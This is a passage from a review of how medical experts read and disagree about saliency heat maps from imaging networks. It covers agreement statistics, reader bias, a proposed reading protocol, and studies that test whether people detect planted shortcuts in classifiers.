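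Kappa depends on how common each answer is. Suppose the two readers still disagree on 15 maps, but now both report a shortcut on 42 and neither does on 43. Raw agreement is still 0.85, yet kappa rises to 0.70. Kappas from studies with different mixes of images are therefore hard to compare.

Very small samples make this worse. In *LungCraft*, a paper on a lung cancer model, two reviewers judged whether six Grad-CAM maps matched the tumour. Raw agreement was 83.3% and kappa was 0.45, which the paper attributes to this dependence on a dominant answer. But a single disagreement among six yes-or-no answers cannot produce a kappa of 0.45. The numbers do fit if both reviewers called the same five maps relevant and gave the sixth two different lower ratings. Kappa would be 1 if those lower ratings were merged into "not relevant", and 0 if one reviewer had instead called the sixth map relevant. A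 statistic that one rating can change this much can't support a conclusion, and the paper itself presents the review as exploratory.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers. Fleiss' kappa does the same for larger groups, as long as every map gets the same number of readings. It takes the share of reader pairs that agree on each map, averages those shares over all the maps and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if three of four readers see a shortcut, three of the six pairs agree, so that map contributes 0.5 to the average.

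Krippendorff's alpha works better when readers skip some maps or answer on a scale. It can be calculated with missing answers, and it can count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Gandomkar and colleagues would have needed alpha because the number of annotations varied from region to region. They reported percentages instead, so it is unclear how much of their 70% agreement is due to chance.

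Agreement between experts can't be measured unless they rate the same maps. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three blood pathologists each rated a different set of 50 Grad-CAM maps, giving an average of 4.3 out of 5 for whether the maps focused on relevant parts of the cell. The paper calls this strong expert consensus, but it also states that the design rules out any measure of agreement between raters. A second pathologist might have rated the first one's 50 maps quite differently.

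### Agreement with the map is something else

Many papers on experts and heat maps report "agreement" between the experts and the map, which is a poor measure of whether the experts agree with each other. For example, twelve readers who all reject the same map agree with each other perfectly, even though none of them agrees with the map.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, report how well readers agreed with a heat map and with each other. Twelve UK radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports looked at X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. They marked any abnormality, saw a Grad-CAM map and then judged how well it matched their marks. In 144 readings where they had found something abnormal, they disagreed with the map's location 45.8% of the time, agreed partly 31.9% and agreed fully 22.2%. The 45.8%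 measures disagreement with the map, not between experts. For agreement between readers, the paper gives Fleiss' kappas of 0.58 and 0.41 for two groups of five and seven readers, and 0.23 for the six examinations that all twelve read. These kappas appear to concern whether the X-ray examination was normal or abnormal, not the map.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas between 0.88 and 0.91 for lesion detection. Three radiologists checked whether Grad-CAM maps covered clinically significant tumour areas in 912 CT images. The kappas show that the radiologists agreed about where the tumours were, but not how often they gave the same verdict on a map. The images also come from only 24 patients, about 38 images each, and many presumably resemble one another. These kappas therefore don't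 contradict Gandomkar's 12%, or show that one group of radiologists reads heat maps far better than the other.

Similar approval rates don't establish agreement either. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, three pathologists judged whether each of 100 heat maps was consistent with the structures they would use themselves. The most approving pathologist accepted 89% of the maps and the least approving 84%, which the paper treats as a sign of stability. These two pathologists rejected 11 and 16 maps. If the 11 were all among the 16, the two agreed on 95% of the maps, but if there was no overlap, they agreed on 73%, slightly less than expected by chance at those approval rates. The paper's kappa of 0.79 compares the experts with the model, so it doesn't measure how much the experts agreed with each other.

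Two more papers report high figures of this kind. Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, report 93.6% total or partial agreement for Grad-CAM, but this is agreement between features of the maps and clinical criteria for melanoma. *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment* reports a kappa of 0.85 between maps and a consensus of radiologists and a kappa of 0.82 between radiologists, which are easy to confuse.

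Experts can agree about whether to trust a model and still read its heat maps differently. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) showed seven radiologists five heat maps from a network that detects a group of muscle diseases in MRI scans. Five of the radiologists said they distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it, but their reasons varied. Some found the maps too broad, and others found them incomplete. One positive comment was that a map picked out the healthier part of the muscle, and one criticism was that a map covered only some of the healthy tissue.

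The radiologists may have been right to distrust the maps, which did badly on a removal check. The researchers blurred the regions marked as most important first, then repeated the test starting with the least important, and the order made an average difference of only 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The radiologists' complaints about the maps are therefore weak evidence about the network.

### Where, what and whether it is a fault

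Readers probably agree most about where a map is bright, less about what is there, and least about whether the model is wrong to rely on it. None of these studies had the same readers answer all three questions about the same maps, so the evidence for this is indirect.

Experts do seem to agree less on finer questions about "what". In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2024), three raters annotated images of prostate tissue without a heat map. They labelled the Gleason pattern (the standard grade for this cancer), then the features that justified it, then more specific versions of those features. At least two raters agreed on the pattern for 97.5% of the tissue pixels, on the features for 86.4%, and on the specific versions for 67.8%. All three agreed for 61%, 45% and 30%, respectively.

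Part of that decline occurs because a longer list of labels gives experts more ways to differ. In *Machine learning outperforms clinical experts in classification of hip fractures*, two experts agreed on the broad class of fracture in 70.4% of radiographs and on the subclass in 59.2%. After correction for chance, agreement was similar at the two levels, with kappas of 0.55 and 0.49. The prostate figures have no such correction, so they probably overstate the decline.

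Even locating the affected area can be hard. Before the seven radiologists in the muscle study commented on the maps, they outlined the affected areas in the five scans themselves. The average share of each radiologist's marked area that lay inside a senior radiologist's outline ranged from 48% to 97%. Comparing outlines is a strict test of agreement, however. Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, asked four radiologists to outline the fracture in 27 X-rays of the spine and compared the outlines with Fleiss' kappa. Two radiologists who marked neighbouring halves of the same vertebra would get a kappa of about zero because their outlines would share no pixels, even though they would have named the same bone in words.

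A heat map does part of this task by highlighting an area, but the reader still has to decide where the bright area ends and which structures under it matter. On a coarse Grad-CAM map, those decisions may be most of the task.

None of these studies gives a figure for how far readers agree on whether the model has a fault. The closest questions concern plausibility. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) had six neurosurgeons rate how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), three radiologists rated the clinical correctness of explanations on a seven-point scale, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from faithfulness. A low rating on either question could mean that the network relies on the wrong thing, or that it relies on the right thing and the map misrepresents it. Two readers who both give a map 2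 out of 7 could therefore disagree about whether the network is at fault.

So the expected order has some support for broad and fine labels. The rest of the order is still a guess, but a reasonable one, because judging a fault also requires a view on the first two questions.

### Disagreement that was there before the map

Radiologists disagree about X-rays even without AI, so when they disagree about a heat map, they may just be disagreeing about the X-ray itself. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) say radiologists will probably also differ in how they interpret the severity scores that AI tools attach to images, as they already do with the images themselves.

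The muscle study shows most clearly how large this effect can be. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also calculated what share of each map's total importance fell inside each radiologist's outline. For the fifth image, the shares were 0.46, 0.64, 0.02, 0.61, 0.84, 0.67 and 0.00, and the share for the senior radiologist's outline was 0.80. The map was the same every time, so the range from 0 to 0.84 comes from differences between the outlines. Some of that range reflects the size of the outlines, because a larger outline includes more of the map. Still, one of these radiologists could have called the map mostly right and another completely wrong, even if they agreed about what it showed.

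To separate the two kinds of disagreement, a study needs readings of the same images by the same people with and without the map, and a figure for agreement between readers in both conditions. The main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Without a map | With a map | Can it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandomkar and colleagues | Nothing | 36 radiologists described regions | No |
| Rainey and colleagues | 12 radiographers diagnosed and located abnormalities | The same readers answered again | The design could, but the paper gives one kappa per set of examinations |
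| Nady and colleagues | Three radiologists read 912 images | The same readers read them again | The design could, but the paper gives one range of kappas |
| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues | Seven radiologists outlined five images | The same readers commented on five maps | Partly, because the outlines show disagreement that preceded the maps |
| Pe and colleagues | Four radiologists outlined 27 images | Nothing | No, because nobody read a map |

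Gandomkar and colleagues recognise the gap and suggest a study in which radiologists label the areas before and after seeing the map. They also note that a single slice lacks information radiologists normally use to tell a vessel from a nodule. A vessel running through the slice can look like a small round nodule, and only the neighbouring slices show that it continues. Some of the disagreement they measured may therefore come from the missing slices rather than the heat map.

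Radiologists who read every image first without the heat map and then with it may remember the images the second time. In the study by Nady and colleagues, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% on the second reading, and some of that gain could come from familiarity. Bernstein and colleagues propose a design that avoids this problem. They intend it for comparing two ways of presenting AI scores, but it would also work for heat maps. Every radiologist reads every case in both conditions, about 30 days apart, and half of them start with each condition. Fleiss' kappa then measures how well the radiologists agree in each condition.

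Some studies reviewed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) measure agreement between clinicians before and after they see an AI system's output. Others measure how consistent each clinician is, for instance by including four duplicate samples. Duplicates take little effort to add and are well worth including. If a radiologist reads the same map differently a week later, a disagreement with a colleague may only reflect that inconsistency.

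In the task that Gandomkar and colleagues set, the heat map also told the radiologists where to look, so a condition with no map isn't quite the right comparison. A fairer one would mark the same region with a simple rectangle and ask radiologists to name the region. If they disagreed about the rectangle as often as about the heat map, their disagreement would be about anatomy. The engineer could then look only at pairs of readers who gave the region the same name and check how often they drew the same conclusion about the network. Two radiologists may both see a vessel and still differ over whether the network used the vessel or the tissue around it. None of these studies measured that kind of disagreement, which matters most for debugging.

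## Why readings differ and how to organise the reading

A heat map marks a place but doesn't show which property mattered there, so two radiologists who agree that it highlights a vessel can still disagree about the network. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) describe this as answering "where" but not "what". They interviewed experts who identify birds from photographs or diagnose patients from radiographs. The experts marked regions, much as a heat map does, but also explained what was informative about each one. One birdwatcher circled a vireo's legs because they were thicker than a warbler's, and its eye because the ring around it was broken.

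An experiment with 336 students suggests that a heat map can mark the right places and still convey little if it doesn't say what to look for there. The students, who were not expert birdwatchers, learned to distinguish three pairs of similar species. After each guess, one group saw the right answer with labelled arrows pointing to the distinguishing features, a second saw it with a heat map over the same features, and a third saw only the answer. Pazzani and colleagues drew the heat maps by hand, so the maps marked exactly the right places. Yet the heat-map group learned no faster than the group without an explanation, while the group with labelled arrows learned significantly faster. The students were learning about birds, however, and not judging a network.

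Adding labels to a network's heat map would not be a simple fix, because an expert who writes "narrowed joint space" next to a bright patch is recording their own reading of the patch, which may be wrong.

### Readers fill the gap with what they know

*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* describes how pathologists are supposed to use such maps. The review's example map highlights poorly differentiated cells, which no longer look like the tissue they came from. If the model predicts a high-risk tumour, the pathologist can judge whether those cells fit the prediction. But recognising the cells as poorly differentiated takes a pathologist's training, and an engineer might see only that the patch is darker than its surroundings.

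Expertise can also make a meaningless highlight look convincing. Dermatologists often treat features at the border of a skin lesion as signs of melanoma, and some attribution methods highlight edges whatever the network has learned. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues warn that readers may therefore mistake a highlighted border for clinical evidence. A dermatologist can have good medical reasons to approve of a map that an engineer reasonably ignores after comparing it with the output of an edge filter.

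Experts can also disagree about how much of the evidence a network should use. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same bird photographs, with different random starting weights. On one image, Grad-CAM highlighted a different field mark for each network, and birdwatchers use both marks to identify that species. One reader could approve of either map because the mark is genuine, and another could object that it leaves out the other mark. The two readers might agree about what the network used and disagree only about whether one mark is enough.

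Other kinds of explanation leave different things open. Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022), in *The Explainability Paradox*, studied how users interact with samples of several kinds in digital pathology. The samples explained a model that classifies cells by Ki-67, a protein that marks dividing cells. Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*, an index page for the study's code, lists seven examples of five kinds:

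- Saliency maps showed the most relevant pixels, either for one cell or for a whole region.
- Concept attribution showed the features that counted most towards a positive classification.
- Prototypes showed typical positive and negative cells.
- Counterfactuals showed generated cells that changed gradually, along one or two dimensions, with the model's classification of each.
- Trust scores pointed out low-confidence classifications for review.

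A counterfactual comes closest to showing the missing "what", because the reader can see which change in appearance goes with a change in classification. The questionnaire had four rating questions for each example, covering whether it was intelligible, informative and valuable to the user. Evans and colleagues report that their results raise difficult dilemmas for developers and that pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations. This preference isn't specific to heat maps, since prototypes and counterfactuals are visual too.

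It also gives little evidence of whether pathologists would reach the same conclusion about a model. According to Ecosyste.ms, the researchers mocked up the counterfactuals and made most of the other graphics in an image editor. That is a sensible way to find out which displays people like, but it provides no correct reading to check their answers against.

### Readers favour what they already believe

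Suppose a heat map for the knee network highlights both the joint and the hospital tag. A radiologist who has already diagnosed arthritis may take the joint as the network's reason and dismiss the tag as noise. A colleague who thinks the knee is healthy will look for the cause of the network's error and may settle on the tag. *Decoding pathology* warns that judgements of saliency maps are prone to confirm what pathologists expect. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that clinicians may infer a mechanism where none exists, especially when the map fits their intuition.

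The most detailed measurement of this tendency concerns a numerical estimate rather than a heat map. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, the experts repeated the task with help from a real cell-detection network. They saw the network's own percentage, along with the tumour cell and the normal cell it was most confident about. They could also choose to see coloured dots over the cells it had detected. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second timer.

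The researchers asked whether experts follow wrong advice more readily when it resembles their own wrong estimate. They first looked at cases where the expert and the network had erred in the same direction. For every extra point between the network's figure and the expert's first estimate, the expert's final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the network's figure.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this result alone does not establish confirmation bias. Suppose a pathologist always moves 39% of the way from her first estimate towards the network's. If she first estimates 40% and the network's estimate is 50%, she ends at 43.9%, 6.1 points short of it. If the network's estimate is 60%, she ends at 47.8%, 12.2 points short. The shortfall grows by 0.61 points for each point of initial difference, giving a slope of 0.61 even though she treats all advice alike.

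They therefore estimated how much weight the experts gave to their own first estimate and to the network's, using only cases where the first and final estimates were both wrong:

| | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of network's figure | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network within 15 points of the first estimate, and wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| Network more than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

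The experts seem to have relied more on the network when it shared their mistake, but the difference in weights probably overstates this. In the first row the two figures are close together by construction, so it is hard to tell which one an expert followed. A simpler measure, the share of the distance that experts moved towards the network's figure, was 0.55 in the first row and 0.49 in the second. Discounting advice far from one's own estimate can also be sensible, especially when it comes from a network that was accurate on only about half the images. The difference in confidence is more worrying, because the experts were more confident when they and the network were wrong together.

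Explanations can have a similar effect. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study of decisions about admitting cancer patients with COVID-19, in which people used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decision but didn't change their minds when the explanations contradicted it. If readers treat heat maps the same way, they will scrutinise a faulty network's map least when it happens to match their diagnosis.

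Time pressure unexpectedly lowered the slope from 0.65 to 0.56, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as weaker confirmation bias. But the timed experts also moved further towards the network's figure in general, 55% of the way instead of 49%, and that alone lowers the slope. It is safer to conclude that hurried experts depend more on the AI, which is a good reason not to time people who are looking for its faults.

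### The order of the maps seems to matter little

A reader's trust in a model also depends on how well the model has done so far. In an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, users who saw a system's correct decisions first came to rely on it too much, and those who saw its errors first came to distrust it. If heat maps worked the same way, two experts could disagree just because they saw the maps in different orders.

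*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 online participants. The study was motivated by explanatory interactive learning, in which users correct a model's explanations and the model learns from the corrections. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing a face and a box showing where a fictitious model had supposedly found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

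The first experiment had 359 participants and one session of 40 images, with 60% of the boxes correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The participants' own boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the face in each group, and trust in the model hardly differed between groups.

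The clearest order effect involved misplaced boxes on difficult images. Participants' boxes overlapped the model's by 19% in the group that saw most of the errors early and by 24% in the other two groups. Early errors apparently made people slightly less willing to follow the model. The difference is small, but even perfect corrections would have overlapped the model's boxes by about 12.5%, because half of the misplaced boxes still overlapped the correct position by a quarter. The early-error group exceeded that baseline by 6.5 points and the others by 11.5.

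In the second experiment, 354 participants did two sessions and were told that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, and the second session was identical for everyone. Agreement with the model in the second session was 63%, 62% and 61% respectively, so the first session had no significant effect on it. The effects on accuracy were again tiny. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

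This is good evidence that order is a minor problem when readers can check the explanation for themselves. Most people can find a face in an image without the model's help, but someone deciding whether a network used a vessel or the tissue around it has no such check. The one clear effect appeared on difficult images, so order could matter more for ambiguous heat maps. Shuffling the maps separately for each reader takes almost no effort and is worth doing anyway.

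### Colour scale and threshold

Drawing a heat map requires choosing how to turn importance scores into colours. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used heat maps to study mistakes by language models. They looked for the point where a model chose a wrong token (a word or piece of a word) over a correct one, and coloured the preceding text by how strongly each token had pushed the model towards either choice. They scaled the colours by the largest score after excluding special tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, because these often receive very large scores.

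Suppose the opening marker scores 10 and the word "commas", in an instruction not to use any, scores −1. "Commas" then gets 10% of the full colour intensity and nearly disappears, though it may be the brightest word on the map if the marker is left out. Leaving out the marker makes the map readable, but it can also remove part of the explanation for a mistake. For one maths problem, a more detailed analysis by Tan and colleagues traced the mistake mainly to biases inside the model, especially the influence of the opening marker.

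Thresholds cause a similar problem. If the joint has an importance of 0.50 and the hospital tag 0.30, software that hides everything below 50% of the maximum shows both, but a 70% cutoff shows only the joint. Scaling each map to its own maximum is also risky, because 0.06 on one map can then look as important as 0.60 on another. These examples show how much the picture can change, but not how often experts would change their conclusions. An engineer can avoid the issue by giving every reader the same settings and access to the original scores.

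### A protocol for reading

Each of these causes suggests a precaution. For the knee network, the full procedure could look like this:

1. Before seeing any maps, each reader writes down which features a good network should use and which would indicate a fault.
2. The engineer computes maps of the same radiographs for the network under study, for a network known to be sound and for an untrained one, all with the same colour scale and threshold.
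3. The readers practise on a few shared maps, discuss their disagreements and write down what each answer means.
4. Each reader then works alone through new maps in a different random order, without a timer and without knowing which network produced which map.
5. For every map, the reader answers separate questions: where is it bright, what is there, which property could the network have used, would using it be a fault, and how certain is the answer? "Cannot tell" is always an option.
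6. The engineer keeps every reading, including those that only one person gave.

Writing down expectations first makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the map highlighted was reasonable. But sometimes nobody knows what to expect. *Decoding pathology* gives the example of models that predict certain mutations, for which pathologists have described no typical appearance. Readers can still list what should not matter, such as pen marks, tissue folds and scanner artefacts. People may defend an expectation more stubbornly once they have written it down, but the list at least lets the engineer see when that happens.

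The extra networks show how much of a reading comes from the reader. If a radiologist reports reliance on the joint in 70% of the maps from the network under study and 65% of those from the untrained network, the reports contain almost no information about the network under study. The sound network shows how often the same radiologist raises a false alarm. It is the more useful comparison when the untrained network's maps are obvious noise, as they may be.

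Hiding the networks' identities keeps a reader from going easy on a model that a respected colleague built. The engineer can still tell readers that the maps come from several networks in random order, which follows Pesenti and colleagues' advice that users should know when a model has changed. It also helps to withhold each network's prediction until the reader has answered the questions about where and what, since seeing the prediction may influence the answers.

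Asking readers separate questions makes their disagreements easier to act on. If two readers name different structures, an anatomist may be able to settle the disagreement. If they agree on the structure but name different properties, the engineer can try to change one property without changing the other. If they disagree only about whether using that property is a fault, no experiment on the network will help, and they need to discuss what the model is for.

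Averaging the readings would throw this information away. Suppose nine readers think the network used the joint, and one thinks it used the hospital tag. A majority vote gives "joint" and discards the tag, a specific suspicion that the engineer could test. The majority is often a reasonable guide in diagnosis, but in debugging one correct suspicion is enough to find the fault. If the list of suspicions grows long, the engineer can start with those that are most specific and would do the most harm if true.

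The individual precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect, and the studies described here don't test the whole protocol. The practice round has the most direct support.

### What practice and discussion achieve

Two annotators working with Tan and colleagues independently sorted language-model mistakes into three groups: those the heat map explained, those that became clear only in a more detailed diagram of the model's internal states, and those that neither explained. They then discussed the definitions, resolved ambiguities and labelled cases again. For mistakes that were at least partly explained, they also recorded whether the model had given too little weight to relevant words, too much to irrelevant ones, or both.

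| What the annotators judged | Test set | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the mistake was explained | IFEval (following instructions) | 71.4% of 21 cases | Not reported |
| | MATH (mathematics) | 50.0% of 16 cases | Not reported |
| | EvalPlus (programming) | 47.4% of 19 cases | 88.2% of 34 cases |
| What had gone wrong | IFEval | 38.9% of 18 cases | Not reported |
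| | MATH | 40.0% of 5 cases | Not reported |
| | EvalPlus | 58.3% of 12 cases | 83.3% of 24 cases |

Within EvalPlus, agreement rose from 47.4% on the first 19 cases to 88.2% on 34 cases. This is a fairer comparison than 71.4% to 88.2%, because those two figures come from different test sets. The paper's totals imply about 53 usable EvalPlus cases, so the 34 were probably the ones left after the first 19. If so, the result is more impressive, because the annotators were applying their definitions to new cases and not just revising old answers.

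Before discussion, the annotators agreed about what had gone wrong in only 7 of 18 IFEval cases, even though they had the same maps and the same list of categories. To decide that a model gave a word too little weight, a reader must judge how much weight the word deserved, which a heat map does not show.

The 88% agreement may not hold elsewhere, because the samples are small, the percentages include agreement by chance, and the cases were unusually clear. Tan and colleagues kept only mistakes for which they could identify both the wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on track. These were about one in five of the EvalPlus failures, and annotators may agree less about the rest.

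Greater agreement also need not mean more accurate readings. Suppose two radiologists each judge correctly in 80 of 100 cases whether a map reveals a shortcut, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 64 cases and both wrong in 4, so they agree in 68. They then discuss the maps and agree to treat any highlight outside the joint as a sign of a shortcut. If this rule is right in 70 cases and they both apply it perfectly, their agreement rises from 68% to 100% while their accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

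AI assistance can also raise agreement, but higher agreement doesn't establish that the shared answer is right. In *Augmented reality microscopy to bridge trust*, 11 pathologists scored difficult biopsies for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. When an AI model's output was overlaid on the microscope view, the share of cases on which all 11 agreed rose from 43% to 69%. This increase could mean that the pathologists became more accurate or that they followed the AI into the same errors.

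The same could happen in the practice round, particularly if a senior radiologist leads the discussion. The engineer can reduce the risk by including practice maps from networks with known faults and revealing those faults only after everyone has committed to a reading.

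## Whether readers find faults that are known to be there

An engineer can reveal the fault behind a practice heat map only if she knows what it is, and the surest way to know is to plant it. Researchers train a network to rely on a shortcut, confirm that it does, and then test whether people notice the shortcut from the network's explanations. They also need a sound network for comparison, because a reader who called every network faulty would catch every planted fault.

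### Planting a shortcut and confirming it

In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training images for three tasks: grading arthritis in knee X-rays, telling ten dog breeds apart, and sorting children's hand X-rays into five stages of development ("bone age"). For bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty class. They trained other networks on images with vertical stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

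Training on tagged images does not guarantee that a network uses the tag, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to class j, added the signal to each one, and counted the share that moved to class j:

spurious score = P(network assigns x with the signal to j | network does not assign x to j)

Suppose a bone-age network places 40 of 200 untagged X-rays in the pre-puberty class and 160 elsewhere. The engineer adds the tag to those 160. If 144 of them move to pre-puberty, the score is 144/160 = 0.90. If 12 move, it is 0.075. The other 40 images don't count because they were already in that class.

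Adebayo and colleagues call a network spurious if it scores above 0.85 for any of the three signals, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Many real shortcuts probably fall between these thresholds and are left out. For example, a network that uses a tag as one clue among several might score 0.4. Readers in this experiment therefore faced the most obvious cases, and anyone who misses those is unlikely to do better with a partial shortcut. A "normal" network may also have learned some other shortcut that nobody planted, because the scores cover only three signals.

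Another way to confirm a planted fault is to test the network on backgrounds alone. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as if the animals were still there, which leaves little doubt that it had learned to rely on the backgrounds.

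In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were correct. They tested each network on photographs without captions and, if its accuracy stayed high, concluded that it relied mainly on the picture. This check is loose, because a network that can classify photographs without captions may still use captions when they are present.

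### Comparing the maps by computer

Adebayo and colleagues first compared the heat maps numerically in the 2022 study, using an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. The table shows their results for plain gradients in the bone-age task:

| Comparison | Purpose | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of an image with the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal | Does the map show a known shortcut? | 0.65 | 0.21 |
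| Faulty and sound networks' maps of the same image without the signal | Could the map raise suspicion of an unknown shortcut? | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of the same image with the signal | Could the map cause a false alarm? | 0.51 | 0.48 |

A score of 0.65 suggests that the faulty network's map highlights the tag, so an engineer who already suspects the tag could look for it there. She would have to choose tagged images and use a map that explains the score for the class the tag predicts, in this case pre-puberty. A map for another class might not show the tag.

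But the sound network's maps of tagged images also resembled the ideal map, with a score of 0.56. To tell the two networks apart, a reader would have to notice the gap between 0.65 and 0.56. Across the four attribution methods and three tasks, this gap ranged from 0.21 in the right direction to 0.05 in the wrong one. It went in the wrong direction with plain gradients on the dog photographs, where the sound network's maps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the faulty network's (0.71). These results fit the tiny differences that Clark and colleagues found in the watermark study.

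Guided Backpropagation seems best at revealing the tag, with a score of 0.81 for bone age. But it also scored 0.61 for the sound network and failed the randomisation test, so it may show the tag whether or not the network relies on it.

Every method did badly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Scores against the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. One plausible reason is that blur has no edges to highlight. Even a perfect map would only colour the background, without showing that the sharpness of the background mattered.

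### When the shortcut is not in the picture

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at X-rays that lack it. The similarity of 0.37 applies to this case. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if a faulty network's maps of ordinary images closely resemble those of a sound network, she will see no sign of the fault in them. They conclude that the methods do not reveal a shortcut she doesn't already know about.

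The number gives that conclusion little support. On the paper's scale, similarity is weak from 0.2 to 0.4, moderate from 0.5 to 0.7 and high above 0.75. So the two networks' maps looked rather different, which if anything should have improved the engineer's chances. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, comes close to fitting the argument.

The score of 0.37 is also hard to interpret because the scale lacks suitable reference points. As a reference point for the low end, Adebayo and colleagues note that two random images score close to zero. But two maps of the same hand may share its outline, so even maps from unrelated networks could score well above zero. For the high end, the paper reports no comparison between two sound networks, although the researchers trained five of each kind from different random starting points.

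That comparison would have helped show whether the shortcut changed the maps of ordinary images. If two sound networks typically reached 0.80, then 0.37 would mean that the shortcut had changed the maps greatly. If they also reached only 0.37, the difference would be ordinary variation between training runs. That could easily be so, since the two bird networks that Pazzani and colleagues trained from different random starts highlighted different field marks on the same photograph.

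Even a large difference between the maps would not help much in practice, because the engineer has only one network and no fault-free version to compare it with. Viewed on its own, the faulty network's map may not look wrong.

The conclusion may still be correct, for the simpler reason that a faithful map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag. At most, the map might look odd in another way, such as by giving little importance to the bones, and the engineer would have to recognise that as a sign of a fault.

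TCAV and influence functions depend just as much on the user knowing what to look for. TCAV scores revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested those concepts. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks, though this doesn't show that there is none. Influence functions returned more tagged training images for a tagged test image if the network relied on the tag, but someone had to choose a tagged test image first.

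Influence rankings can make a faulty network look better. A common measure of a ranking's quality is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. Every tagged training image was from the pre-puberty class, so reliance on the tag raised that share.

All these comparisons treat a shortcut as unknown when it is missing from the material the engineer examines. In a real hospital, the tag is probably on many of the X-rays, but nobody has told her to suspect it. Measuring whether she would notice it anyway requires a study with human participants.

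### Asking people for a verdict

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people for the 2022 study. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw TCAV scores, influential training images or heat maps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image. The median ratings were:

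| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 when people saw only its predictions and 3 when they had any of the three explanations. The paper marks all three explanation results as statistically significant. The only median on the negative side of the scale was a 2, from people who had both a warning and TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when users don't know about the shortcut.

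This is a strict standard. People who saw only predictions rated both models 4, while unwarned people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. That drop from 4 to 3 could be useful if it leads an undecided reviewer to ask for further tests before a hospital installs the model. Influence functions, however, produced a median rating of 3 in all four conditions, so they seem to have made people doubtful in general without helping them find the fault.

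The medians don't show whether anyone saw the shortcut. A participant might have given a 3 because the tag looked suspicious, or because the heat map was speckled and hard to understand. Whole-number medians are also crude. Oddly, among people who had a warning but no explanation, the faulty model got a better median than the sound one. Probably the warning made them look for faults, but the predictions didn't help them find any.

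*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, counts this experiment and its 2020 predecessor as evidence that the maps help people detect biased models. Müller disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues mainly about the standard. Müller asks whether the maps moved people's ratings in the right direction, while Adebayo and colleagues ask whether people rejected the faulty model. The second standard is stricter, and it is the relevant one for someone who has to approve or refuse a model.

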